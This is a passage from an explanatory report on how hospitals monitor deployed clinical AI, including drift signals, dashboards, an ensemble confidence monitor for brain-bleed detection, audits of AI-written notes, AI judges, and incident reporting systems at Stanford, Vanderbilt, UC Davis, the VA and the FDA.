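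Calibration drift is also limited as an early warning, because measuring calibration requires outcomes, which can take weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa therefore examined signals available as soon as the model makes a prediction, mainly missing inputs and late data. These signals tended to worsen before calibration did or at the same time.

In the ward and sepsis systems, recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes were increasingly missing from the models' inputs. A model that runs before the latest blood pressure arrives has less information, even if the patient is no different from last year's patients. When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, the data and workflow signals explained an additional 21 to 28 percent of the variation in calibration, compared with 5 to 7 percent for changes in the patient population.

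Kopanitsa acknowledges that these are associations. Successful treatment makes correct predictions look too high, which could account for part of the decline. Calibration slope fell furthest in the two systems that prompted staff to intervene, one through a list that the ward team reviewed and the other through real-time sepsis alerts. Kopanitsa recommends relying on data signals for early warning partly because treatment is less likely to distort them.

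The study also excluded systems that staff had retrained or whose thresholds they had adjusted. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the average decline is probably larger than it would be in a hospital that maintains its models. Because Kopanitsa analysed the records afterwards, the results show what a monitoring team could have seen, but not whether anybody at the hospital noticed.

A model's performance can also hold steady. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model at a US academic medical centre that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. The team tracked "leading" indicators, which they could check before the 30 days were up, and "lagging" indicators, which they could check only once the outcome was known. Performance on live data stayed consistent with earlier results.

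### Vanderbilt's dashboard

Checking by hand twice a week works for one model but becomes difficult for a hospital with dozens of models whose owners work in different departments. Vanderbilt University Medical Center built the Vanderbilt Algorithmovigilance Monitoring and Operations System (VAMOS) to monitor all of its AI in one place. Peter Embí, who leads the project, coined "algorithmovigilance" by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for side effects after approval.

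*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team decided what to show on the screen. They held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, built a working prototype, and interviewed eight people about it. Specialists from several disciplines then checked the revised design for usability problems.

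The users needed three levels of detail. A dashboard lists every model, a summary expands beneath each entry, and each model has its own page. This lets a governance committee see which of its models need attention, and lets a data scientist open one and look for the cause.

*Creating an AI-Enabled, Academic Learning Health System* (Embí, 2025) shows a mock-up of the dashboard. Each row gives a model's name, whether it is active, how critical it is, and whether its use is clinical, operational or research. Four more columns give its status for performance, process, outcomes and fairness. In the mock-up, a model that predicts hospital readmission has a notice that its alerts are firing more often, and one that predicts bleeding after childbirth has a notice about a difference between urban and rural patients. If any status turns red, the system alerts that model's listed contacts.

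Some of the most useful items on the list are schedules, feedback and notes rather than statistics. Users can see upcoming downtimes and software upgrades, which would have helped the Mayo team with its unannounced reboot. They can also see clinicians' feedback beside the model's metrics, and keep notes and action items for each model. An analyst who sees a small rise in alerts might wait another week before investigating, but is less likely to wait if three nurses complained about the model yesterday.

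Statistics can also miss failures caused by using a good model on the wrong patients. In *Beyond Deployment*, an interview published by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), Susannah Rose of Vanderbilt gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts kidney function in very sick patients in intensive care. If its score were also visible in outpatients' records, it might falsely reassure a doctor into delaying treatment. The model's accuracy in intensive care would not change. To catch this, the monitoring team would need to know where the score appears and who acts on it.

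By 2026 the system had reached version 1.0 as open-source software, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. Staff can set acceptable limits for each metric and pause a model. Embí hopes that hospitals running the same algorithm will warn each other of problems, which would help with patient groups that are too small for one hospital to monitor easily alone. A hospital with many Hispanic patients, for instance, might notice a problem that another hospital has too few such patients to detect. Salwei and colleagues studied what users needed from the system, but its detection rate has not yet been measured, and even a well-designed dashboard may miss failures.

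### An ensemble check for brain bleeds

The systems at Mayo and Vanderbilt track a model's behaviour over many patients, but radiologists also need to know whether to trust its output for the scan they are reading. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which monitors AI that detects bleeding inside the skull.

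The monitor consists of five smaller models with different designs, each trained to detect bleeds. When the hospital's main AI reads a scan, all five read it too. The share that agrees with the main AI is the confidence score. Depending on the score, the radiologist might accept the output, look more closely or ask a colleague. The method needs only the main AI's answer, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose internal workings are secret.

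Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on a dataset of nearly 3,000 scans. When the main AI classified a scan as showing a bleed, low-confidence warnings improved accuracy at every bleed prevalence they considered, and the benefit substantially outweighed the false alarms. When it classified a scan as showing no bleed, the warnings gave modest gains if bleeds were common, but the false alarms often outweighed the gains if bleeds were rare.

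For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and that the main AI is right about 90 percent of the scans with a bleed and 90 percent of those without. Suppose also that the monitor warns about 60 percent of the main AI's errors and 10 percent of its correct answers.

| Main AI's answer | Correct answers | Errors | Justified warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 90 | 90 | 54 | 9 |
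| No bleed | 810 | 10 | 6 | 81 |

Most warnings about reported bleeds are justified, but only 6 of the 87 warnings about scans reported as clear are. If 400 of the 1,000 scans contained a bleed, a much larger share of the warnings in the second row would be justified (24 of 78).

Still, a hospital might reasonably want the warnings about scans the AI classified as clear. Accuracy counts a missed bleed and a false alarm as one error each, though a missed bleed can kill the patient. Radiologists also struggle to catch what an AI leaves unmarked, as the eye-tracking study of breast screening showed. Whether six caught bleeds justify 81 unnecessary second looks depends on how long each look takes and how many of the six bleeds the radiologist would have found anyway.

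In the test, the monitor's errors were mostly on scans that radiologists also find difficult, such as those with very faint bleeds or features that resemble blood. If the main AI and all five submodels miss the same faint bleed, the radiologist sees full agreement, which is worse than seeing no confidence score. The monitor's performance also differed by sex, age and race, so its warnings would be less reliable for some groups of patients.

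Performance improved as the researchers added submodels and was best with four or five. It also improved with more training data, but most of the gain came from the first quarter of the dataset. This matters to smaller hospitals because every new use requires labelled scans, and labelling takes a radiologist's time. The study tested the monitor on a fixed set of scans, so it does not show how radiologists would respond to the warnings on a busy shift.

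### Owners and stop rules

The evidence from live use is thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical AI after its development and found only 18, including some that did not involve live monitoring. The live studies came mostly from high-income countries, and radiology was overrepresented. The review excluded preprints and hospitals' internal reports, so it will have missed some monitoring, though other hospitals cannot learn from failures that were reported only internally.

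The evidence also lacks the basic numbers a hospital would want for judging a monitoring system: how many failures it catches in a year, how many it misses and how many of its alarms are false. Mayo's log comes closest to providing them, but it is a selection of old emails. For now, the best argument for live monitoring is that it has caught faults, such as the troponin code, that clinicians could not have seen from individual scores.

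Cost is a serious objection to live monitoring. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement believes most health systems lack the staff and funding to monitor AI comprehensively, and almost every system described here comes from a large academic centre. Mayo's experience suggests that the checking itself is inexpensive, and that the main expenses are building the platform, which took six months, and having analysts who can interpret it. Other hospitals can avoid some of that expense because Mayo published its source code and VAMOS is open source. Fang and colleagues also propose sharing the work with vendors by requiring them to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. Small hospitals would benefit most from this rule because they are the least able to build their own platforms.

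The other common objection is that a dashboard achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. Rose makes this point herself, and says of AI in most healthcare organisations, "Often, nobody actually owns it." In that case, the dashboard would detect a failure but nobody would bring it to staff's attention.

A playbook from DiMe recommends a named steward for every model, a safety board that includes clinical, IT and quality leaders, and a fixed sequence of responses: pause the model, recalibrate it, and retire it if recalibration fails. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that hospitals write down alert thresholds, responsible people and criteria for withdrawal before a system goes live. Those responsible need the authority to act on these criteria, which is one reason to involve executives. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health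 Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) lists executive sponsorship as critical to Stanford's approach.

Most of this is advice. El Arab and colleagues did find that monitoring led to action more readily when hospitals had linked it to a corrective process, but the studies they drew on were varied, and none compared hospitals with and without named owners. Mayo is the most concrete example, with one person on duty, fixed days for checking, and a colour that means "stop".

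Even at Mayo, having an owner did not guarantee a quick repair. During the pandemic Mayo furloughed some of its IT staff, and faults that were usually fixed the same day took up to a week to fix. The monitoring team could detect a fault but had to wait for someone else to repair it. A stop rule is most valuable during such delays, because clinicians can stop relying on a faulty score until it is repaired.

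## Live monitoring of generative tools: user feedback, logs and audits

A sepsis model's score can be checked against whether the patient develops sepsis. A summary of a patient's chart is harder to check because it may contain dozens of statements, and two good doctors would write it differently. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no single correct paragraph to compare such text with. The ground truth is a clinician's judgment after reading the output against its source. Clinicians cannot check text as fast as the models write it, since one vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

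Users can ask a chat tool for almost anything. Shah and colleagues sorted the requests that clinicians typed into ChatEHR into 849 groups by medical purpose. A hospital can test the most common requests before launch, but not every possible request. After launch it has to rely on partial methods, such as users' ratings, software logs, clinicians' audits and checks by a second AI model.

### Two measures of ChatEHR's summaries

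In September 2025, Stanford opened ChatEHR's chat window to about 7,000 doctors and advanced practice providers. By the time of the study, 1,075 people had completed the training video, which told them to verify outputs before using them for decisions. They ran 23,000 sessions in about three months. Users can give each response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can describe the error if they choose thumbs-down.

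Roughly 5 percent of users gave feedback, which is about 54 people if "users" means the 1,075 who had trained. Feedback was positive 72.6 percent of the time for summaries of a patient's history, the most common task, and 95.6 percent of the time for identifying barriers to discharge.

Shah and colleagues also ran an automatic check on a 10 percent sample of sessions. It produced the error rates given earlier for 719 summaries: 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, or 2.33 unsupported claims in all. The check has five steps:

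1. Software cuts the summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters.
2. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. For each passage of the summary, it retrieves up to 200 passages of the record with the most similar numbers.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, decides whether the retrieved passages support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage, and explains its decision briefly.
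5. A further prompt (a written instruction to a model) sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations and inaccuracies. It also asks for a rating, from 1 to 5, of the harm that the unedited summary could cause.

If a summary says that a patient had her gallbladder removed, but the software fails to retrieve the passage of the record that mentions the operation, the check will wrongly report a hallucination.

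A rating is one person's opinion of a whole response, and it comes only from people who chose to give one, so the 72.6 percent is not an accuracy rate. The check counts individual statements, whether or not anyone complained about them. A doctor might reasonably give a thumbs-up to a summary that saved her ten minutes but got one date wrong, or a thumbs-down to an accurate summary that left out what she needed. She may also not know that the date is wrong, because finding out means searching the chart, which the summary was supposed to spare her.

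The number of unsupported claims per summary also varied widely around the average of 2.33. About half the summaries had at most one, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. In a manual review of summaries from the pilot, most errors involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care (for example, confusing tests for a lung problem with tests for a heart problem). Some of these errors matter much more than others, but Shah and colleagues report only the number of unsupported claims, not the harm ratings.

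The check also makes errors. Stanford adapted it from *VeriFact* (2025), whose best version matched clinicians' judgments on 88.8 percent of individual claims, about as often as clinicians agreed with each other (88.5 percent). Even a low rate of false alarms can distort a count of rare errors. If a summary has 50 claims, one of them unsupported, and the check catches that one but wrongly rejects 3 percent of the other 49, it will flag about 2.5 claims on average, and more than half of them will be false alarms. Shah and colleagues do not report how often their adapted version agrees with clinicians.

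The check is probably more useful for comparing periods, provided its own errors stay constant. The same method found 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in the July 2025 pilot. The later figure is slightly lower, but the users and their requests had also changed, so the drop is weak evidence that the tool improved.

It also cannot find omissions, because every step starts from what the summary contains. A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can pass with no unsupported claims.

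Stanford plans to add automatic links from each extracted fact to its place in the record. Scout, a similar tool at Duke, already links every claim to an "evidence card" that displays the original note or result, according to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026). Links also let the monitoring team track how often users open source documents, which Shah and colleagues suggest because they expect users to verify less as they get used to the tool. A fall in that number would mean that fewer people were in a position to notice if the summaries got worse, but it would not mean that they had.

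### ChatEHR's automations

ChatEHR also runs seven automations, which apply a fixed prompt to many patients' records. They are easier to monitor than the chat window because the team knows the task in advance. For each new automation, clinicians label a test set of real records, and the team reruns the set whenever a vendor updates or retires the underlying model. The team also periodically extracts some of the same patients' records again and compares them with the originals. This comparison could catch a fault like the renamed troponin code at Mayo.

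Logs record how long each request takes, how much text it uses and any error codes. Shah and colleagues saw few such errors in more than 7,500 jobs, but a job that finishes on time with the wrong answer produces no error code.

Some automations also have agreement buttons in the clinicians' workflow. Clinicians agreed with 81 percent of the hospice suggestions they responded to and 77.9 percent of the suggestions for surgical co-management, in which another service helps care for surgical patients. The target agreement rate for surgical infections is only 10 percent, because that automation is designed to flag many patients so that it misses few. It would therefore rank last by agreement even if it worked as planned.

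Agreement buttons reveal false alarms but not missed patients. The hospice automation screens 600 charts a day to find 10 to 40 eligible patients, according to the Shah Lab, and clinicians give no feedback on the charts it doesn't flag. Suppose it flags 30 patients and misses 6. If a doctor reviewed a random 100 of the 570 unflagged charts, the chance of finding at least one of the six would be about 69 percent. Without such a review, the test set develops the same gap, because the team adds clinicians' responses to it and those responses come from flagged patients.

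In the table of how Stanford monitors each automation, some entries are "NA", for "not available". The screening for transfers to Sequoia Hospital has no performance figure, so Stanford can't estimate how often it is right, though it does estimate that the screening adds at least $2.4 million a year in revenue. Impact is also "NA" where later actions are hard to observe, and in those cases the team relies mainly on users' comments.

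### Feedback after the pilot

A pilot can give a misleading idea of how much feedback a hospital will get later. *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel) describes a chat assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. In a one-month pilot, 28 senior doctors rated 47 of 815 responses, or 5.8 percent. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its doctors, nurses and students. Over the next five months, it had 1,028 users but received only 190 ratings, covering less than 1 percent of responses. The number of ratings also fell, from 47 in the pilot month to an average of fewer than 40 a month, although there were almost 37 times as many users.

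Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and behaved differently because they knew they were being studied. They also list reasons why clinicians don't give feedback, which would apply in any busy hospital: they have little time, rating takes extra clicks, and an answer that is good enough gives them no reason to respond.

The few comments from the pilot were often more useful than the ratings. One doctor noticed that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology, and the team found that the hospital's data system had not indexed the pathology results correctly. Another gave a thumbs-up but commented that the assistant had failed to transcribe the details of an eye operation. A dashboard that counted only ratings would record that answer as a success. The one reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering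 palliative care, which the doctor said was true although it appeared nowhere in the notes.

Of the 190 later ratings, 90 were positive and 100 negative. The other 99 percent of answers had no rating, so these figures don't show what share of all answers were bad. Complaints could even fall as the assistant got worse, if tired users stopped rating it.

Potts and Sudhof's study of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, discussed earlier, gives some idea of how a chatbot can fail without users complaining, although its data are not from healthcare. In 79 percent of failures, the user gave no overt sign of trouble. The most common pattern among these was that the user left. In other cases, the chatbot gave a plausible answer to a different question from the one the user meant, or a confident wrong answer that the user accepted.

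AI models first tagged each conversation for signals such as frustration or an acknowledged correction. A model then judged from the tags alone whether the conversation had failed. Two models agreed on 94 percent of these judgments in a sample. This shows that the method is consistent, but both models could be wrong about the same conversations, and a user who leaves may have got what they wanted.

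Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. A programmer can test code by running it, but a doctor has no equally quick way to check a chart summary. About three-quarters of ChatEHR sessions consist of a single request and response, and the log of such a session doesn't show whether the doctor was satisfied or gave up. Griot and colleagues suggest logging indirect signals, such as the time until a user's next question, but these would need checking against clinicians' opinions before anyone relied on them.

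### From complaint to repair in Hyperscribe

A small number of complaints can still be valuable if someone investigates each one. Hyperscribe, made by the EHR company Canvas Medical, turns the audio of a consultation into structured changes to the patient's chart, such as a new diagnosis or a medication order. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, analysed 107 comments that clinicians submitted between September and December 2025. (The lead author is Aaryan Shah of Canvas Medical, not the leader of Stanford's project.)

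The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe had failed to produce the right chart entries, for instance by reducing a treatment plan to one sentence. Another 22 were about the controls; one user, for example, could not stop a recording while it was paused. Only eight were about statements attributed to the wrong speaker, but these errors could do real harm. In one case, Hyperscribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

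The team could trace this fault because Hyperscribe works in four stages and logs each one. It transcribes the audio, turns the transcript into instructions, fills in the details of each instruction, and converts the result into a chart entry. The team found from the logs that the error arose in the second stage, where the prompt was vague about who was speaking. The fault would have been much harder to trace in a system that produced the whole note in one step. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a transcription service that was better at recognising speakers. Only two more comments of this kind followed.

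Logs do not always reveal the cause of a problem. The team's list of investigation outcomes includes an example of data contamination between patients, with the cause listed as unclear.

The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79 percent in September to 30 percent in December, while the share with praise rose from 14 to 45 percent. Shah, Hines and colleagues take this as evidence that acting on feedback improved the product. That is plausible for the speaker problem, but the overall trend is harder to interpret. The comments came from early adopters, and nobody can calculate a complaint rate without the number of consultations each month. Unhappy users may also have stopped commenting.

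The team's own experiments suggest that newer language models may have helped more than the repairs did. The team tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, scoring each note against criteria that clinicians had written for that case. The median score stayed at 83 to 84 percent after changes to prompts and data formats, but rose to about 95 percent when the team switched to newer models. These tests could not have found the faulty pause control, because the team scored only the finished notes, not the experience of recording them.

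### Auditing AI-written notes at UC Davis

An audit avoids some of the bias in voluntary feedback, because reviewers examine notes whether or not anyone has complained. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes an audit at UC Davis Health in California. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them. For each reviewed note, they recorded four kinds of error and rated severity from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

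| Error type | Meaning | Notes affected | Notes with severity 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental omission | The draft leaves out something the doctor would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | The draft contains false information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion | The draft misattributes or wrongly includes something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
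| Bias | The draft includes or omits something that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

At severity 1, a draft included an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's ability to use a computer. At severity 2, a draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. At severity 4, a draft incorrectly stated that a patient had diabetes, or told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. At severity 5, a draft incorrectly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64).

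Nineteen notes, or 5.3 percent, had an error of severity 4 or 5. If the rate was the same across all 7,545 drafts in the pilot, about 400 had such an error. The doctors should have corrected these errors before signing, but 14.9 percent of the 960 notes with editing data from the vendor had no edits. If serious errors were equally common in unedited notes, about 60 notes went into patients' records with a serious error and no changes. This estimate may be too high, since a doctor is more likely to leave a good draft alone. It also excludes notes that the doctor edited without correcting the error.

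The audit probably missed some errors, too. The doctors reviewed their own visits, typically about four hours later, and did not systematically compare the drafts with a recording. A doctor who had forgotten a remark about a supplement would not notice that the draft left it out. The sample was also not random. The team asked each doctor for 20 reviews and got a median of 11.

Even a careful audit's result depends on how strict the reviewers are. *One note in three* tested this on a fifth of its notes, using an AI model to review possible errors. The model confirmed 9.3 percent of them under a strict instruction and 79.0 percent under a lenient one, with everything else kept the same. Human reviewers also differ in strictness, so two hospitals' error rates are comparable only if they used the same method. Comparing one hospital's rates over time is safer, as long as the instructions don't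 change.

UC Davis hopes to use editing rates as an easier check between audits. If doctors who used to change 10 percent of the words begin to change 2 percent, either the drafts have improved or the doctors have stopped checking. Editing is also partly a matter of taste. The otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat doctors) changed a median of 34.4 percent of the words, about four times as many as the family doctors, yet all 26 notes they reviewed got a perfect score. A change in one doctor's habits is therefore more informative than a comparison between doctors, but someone still has to read some notes to find the reason for the change.

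Feasibility also influences what hospitals measure. *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how a panel at the University of California, San Francisco, chose measures for its AI scribes. Panelists rated each measure from 1 to 9 for importance and for feasibility, and kept those that scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This is sensible, but it can exclude the most informative measures. For example, comparing notes with recordings might score 9 for importance but 3 for feasibility.

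### AI models as judges

Hospitals and vendors use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. This lets them check more text than clinicians can read. The Gemini model in Stanford's check is one example. A judge can check every note, but it misses some kinds of errors, and these may include the ones that matter even when the judge looks accurate overall.

Abou Mrad and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five of 100 notes omit an instruction to seek emergency care. An AI judge passes all five and wrongly fails five good notes, so it agrees with clinicians on 90 percent of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite a paediatric evaluation in which AI judges, asked for a pass or fail, passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

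Omissions are especially hard for AI judges to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a single fact removed, added or altered. They tested how often eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower than the intact one, which would happen half the time by guessing. The judges did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with removed facts. Rewording the prompt or having several judges vote did not produce usable detection. Fox and colleagues think omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text for the judge to examine.

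Splitting the search for omissions into smaller questions helped. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. One version of this method caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of the complete ones. Doctors may be better than the judge at catching omissions, relative to how well each catches other errors. In a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

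A judge that misses some kinds of error can also lead a team to release a worse product. Suppose one version of a scribe omits follow-up instructions from 2 percent of notes, and another produces smoother notes but omits them from 6 percent. A judge that cannot detect omissions will score the second version higher, and a team that trusts the scores will release it. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians who have not seen the judge's scores to compare the old and new versions before release.

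### When the judge drifts

An AI judge usually runs on a vendor's model. If the vendor updates that model, the same notes may get different scores even though the hospital has changed nothing. If a hospital's average note score drops from 90 to 84, staff then have to work out whether the notes got worse or the scoring got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore some of a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Because the examples and human scores don't change, any real shift in the gap between judge and humans must come from the judge. If the judge's scores for the fixed examples also drop by about six points, the judge has probably become stricter. If they stay level, the hospital should look for a change in the scribe or its patients.

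Li tested the method on general chatbot responses and text summaries, not on clinical notes. When Li replaced one version of the judge's model with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary statistical test after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams where nothing had changed. But if the scores for new outputs and for the fixed examples both trigger alarms at about the same time, Li's method attributes the change to the judge, so it could miss a real decline in the product at that moment.

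The fixed examples also go out of date. Suppose a clinic starts treating cancer patients, and the judge does not detect when a note leaves out a chemotherapy dose. Its scores on the fixed set stay the same because that set has no cancer notes, and its scores on new notes may stay high because it misses the omissions. Only someone who checks the new notes against their sources will find the problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians also review fresh cases, including a random sample of those the judge passed, without seeing its verdicts.

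The samples need not be very large. If 5.3 percent of drafts contain a serious error, as at UC Davis, a random sample of 55 drafts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one with such an error. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent would take about 185 drafts, with the same false-alarm risk and power as in the earlier sepsis example. Notes that a judge has already passed should contain fewer serious errors, so clinicians would have to read more of them to learn how many errors the judge misses.

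## Incident reports: what safety reporting systems capture

Clinicians who notice a problem more serious than a clumsy summary can file an incident report, a written account of an event that harmed a patient or could have. The report can include far more detail than a thumbs-down, and it can be shared outside the hospital with people who compare reports from many hospitals.

*A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that official reports omit more than 95 percent of the adverse events documented in medical records. ECRI (2026), a US patient-safety nonprofit, ranks failure to recognize and report harm fifth among its ten main concerns for the year. Neither the estimate nor the ranking is specific to AI. An AI failure adds a further difficulty because the report also has to lead someone to the system that failed.

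### One report from the ward to the regulator

Suppose a nurse finds a surgical patient pale and confused, with very low blood pressure. The EHR shows a low deterioration score because the AI model that computes it has not yet received the latest reading. She calls a doctor, who moves the patient to intensive care. After her shift, she opens the hospital's safety reporting system, selects "delay in treatment" and writes that staff recognised the deterioration late.

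Like most safety reports, the nurse's entry leaves out the model's input, output and version, which an investigator would need to trace this failure. The chart no longer shows the failure either, because the missing blood pressure has since been added to it and the score has risen to a level that fits a very sick patient.

The entry doesn't mention AI, perhaps because the nurse doesn't know that AI produces the score. Joyce and colleagues add that staff also fail to report AI events, or blame them on something else, because of gaps in training and communication and differing levels of trust in the tools. Frequent software updates can also change the risks without users knowing.

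One remedy is an AI flag, a box on the reporting form for events that may involve AI. Two US health systems, Duke Health and MedStar Health, have added one. But Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human-factors centre, called it "a weak solution" at an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), because frontline users may not connect the problem with the AI. Users who don't make that connection, like the nurse in the example, would leave the box empty.

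An inventory of AI tools depends less on the nurse. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable list of every clinical AI tool, with its purpose, its intended users and the person accountable for it. A safety officer who reads about a missed deterioration could look up which models run on that ward and question the people accountable for them. Many inventories record the model's version, but the investigator needs the version in use at the time of the event, so the hospital must keep old entries.

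At Duke, when a report is flagged, an AI clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the ordinary safety review. They look for the cause with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, and the reviewer records the severity, the potential for harm and the remedy. Some other health systems send every report that might involve clinical AI to a specialist. At this stage someone could still recover the tool's output and inputs if the hospital logged them and kept the logs.

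The vendor can identify the version but may never learn of the event, so Joyce and colleagues want hospitals and vendors to define a channel for reporting safety concerns. Ratwani noted that EHR contracts typically place liability on the health system instead of the vendor, and he sees the same happening with AI. A vendor that isn't liable has less reason to investigate. In the example, the vendor could also fairly reply that the model worked as designed and the hospital's data arrived late.

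The hospital may also send the report to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many hospitals. The one that ECRI runs with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has gathered more than 8 million reports. Analysts could use these to spot the same fault at several hospitals, but not if the reports describe delays in treatment without naming the model.

If the model is a medical device, the FDA is the last to receive reports. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). If the vendor concludes that nothing malfunctioned and that the delay caused no serious injury, the FDA may receive no report.

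### Untraceable notes at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its clinicians use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. In January 2026 the VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. According to the OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the teams that introduced the tools had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety.

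The VA inspector general's final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), found no AI-specific way to report an event and no label showing which notes AI had written. Suppose a chat tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, a doctor copies the summary into the record, and a colleague prescribes penicillin. The incident report would probably describe a prescribing error. Even an investigator who suspected the chat tool could not search for other notes with the same fault.

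Such a fault could easily spread, because a popular prompt that tends to omit allergies will do so for everyone who uses it. VA staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal library, 79 of them clinical, and the VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or their output.

The VA had classified its AI scribe as high-impact, a category that requires testing before deployment and human oversight. Staff used the chat tools for similar work, but the VA had not classified them as high-impact, and leaders compared them to search engines. After the January warning, the VA began working with the Defense Health Agency to let staff report AI-related events through the existing safety system. Its health leadership also agreed to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact, as recommended. A reporting route will help with events that staff already attribute to AI, and labels on AI-written text would help them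 recognize others.

### AI in Pennsylvania's safety reports

Pennsylvania collects safety reports from healthcare facilities across the state in one database. Taylor (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, searched it for events involving AI. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025), which published the analysis, says that "very few" reports described AI as a cause or contributing factor, but gives no exact number.

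In most of the sampled reports, AI had helped detect or prevent a problem. For example, it found something on a scan that a person had missed, or warned that a patient was about to get out of bed (though often too late for staff to prevent the fall). In the few harmful cases, AI misread an image, or a new program for a monitoring device sent so many notifications that staff were late to find an urgent one.

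This balance may reflect how staff report events more than how AI performs. The analysts could easily miss a report that did not mention "AI" or name the product. Someone who reports that AI caught a missed finding knows that AI was involved, but someone who followed a wrong suggestion may not. The Patient Safety Authority now asks reporters to write "AI" in the narrative, name the software or device, and describe the full context.

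A single report can still uncover a hospital-wide failure. The Patient Safety Authority describes a nurse whose pager stopped receiving heart-monitor alarms one night. She noticed because she knew that her patient's heart rhythm should have been setting them off. She sent test pages to the other nurses on her unit, found that none of their pagers worked, and alerted her supervisor. The same fault had affected every other unit, and nobody there had noticed. Engineers restored the alarms about two and a half hours after her first report. The account does not mention AI, but AI systems can also fail silently in this way.

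### Reports in the FDA's database

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of adverse events involving medical devices. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. They state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. Their own breakdown does not support the 98 percent figure, because the four largest product codes, the FDA's categories for types of device, hold only 776 of the reports, or 82 percent.

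Even so, a few products dominate the reports, including a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes, with 319, and a consumer blood glucose monitor, with 275. Most authorised devices, however, are in radiology. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 692 radiology devices among 903 that the FDA had authorised. A radiologist who overrules a false mark on a scan has no injury to report, so the database is a poor guide to how often that happens.

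Many reports lack basic facts. All 943 reports omitted the place of the event, 32 percent omitted the date and 30 percent omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 22 percent omitted the date and 13 percent omitted the occupation. Without a date, nobody can work out which version of the software was running. Some manufacturers asked the user for more information but got no reply.

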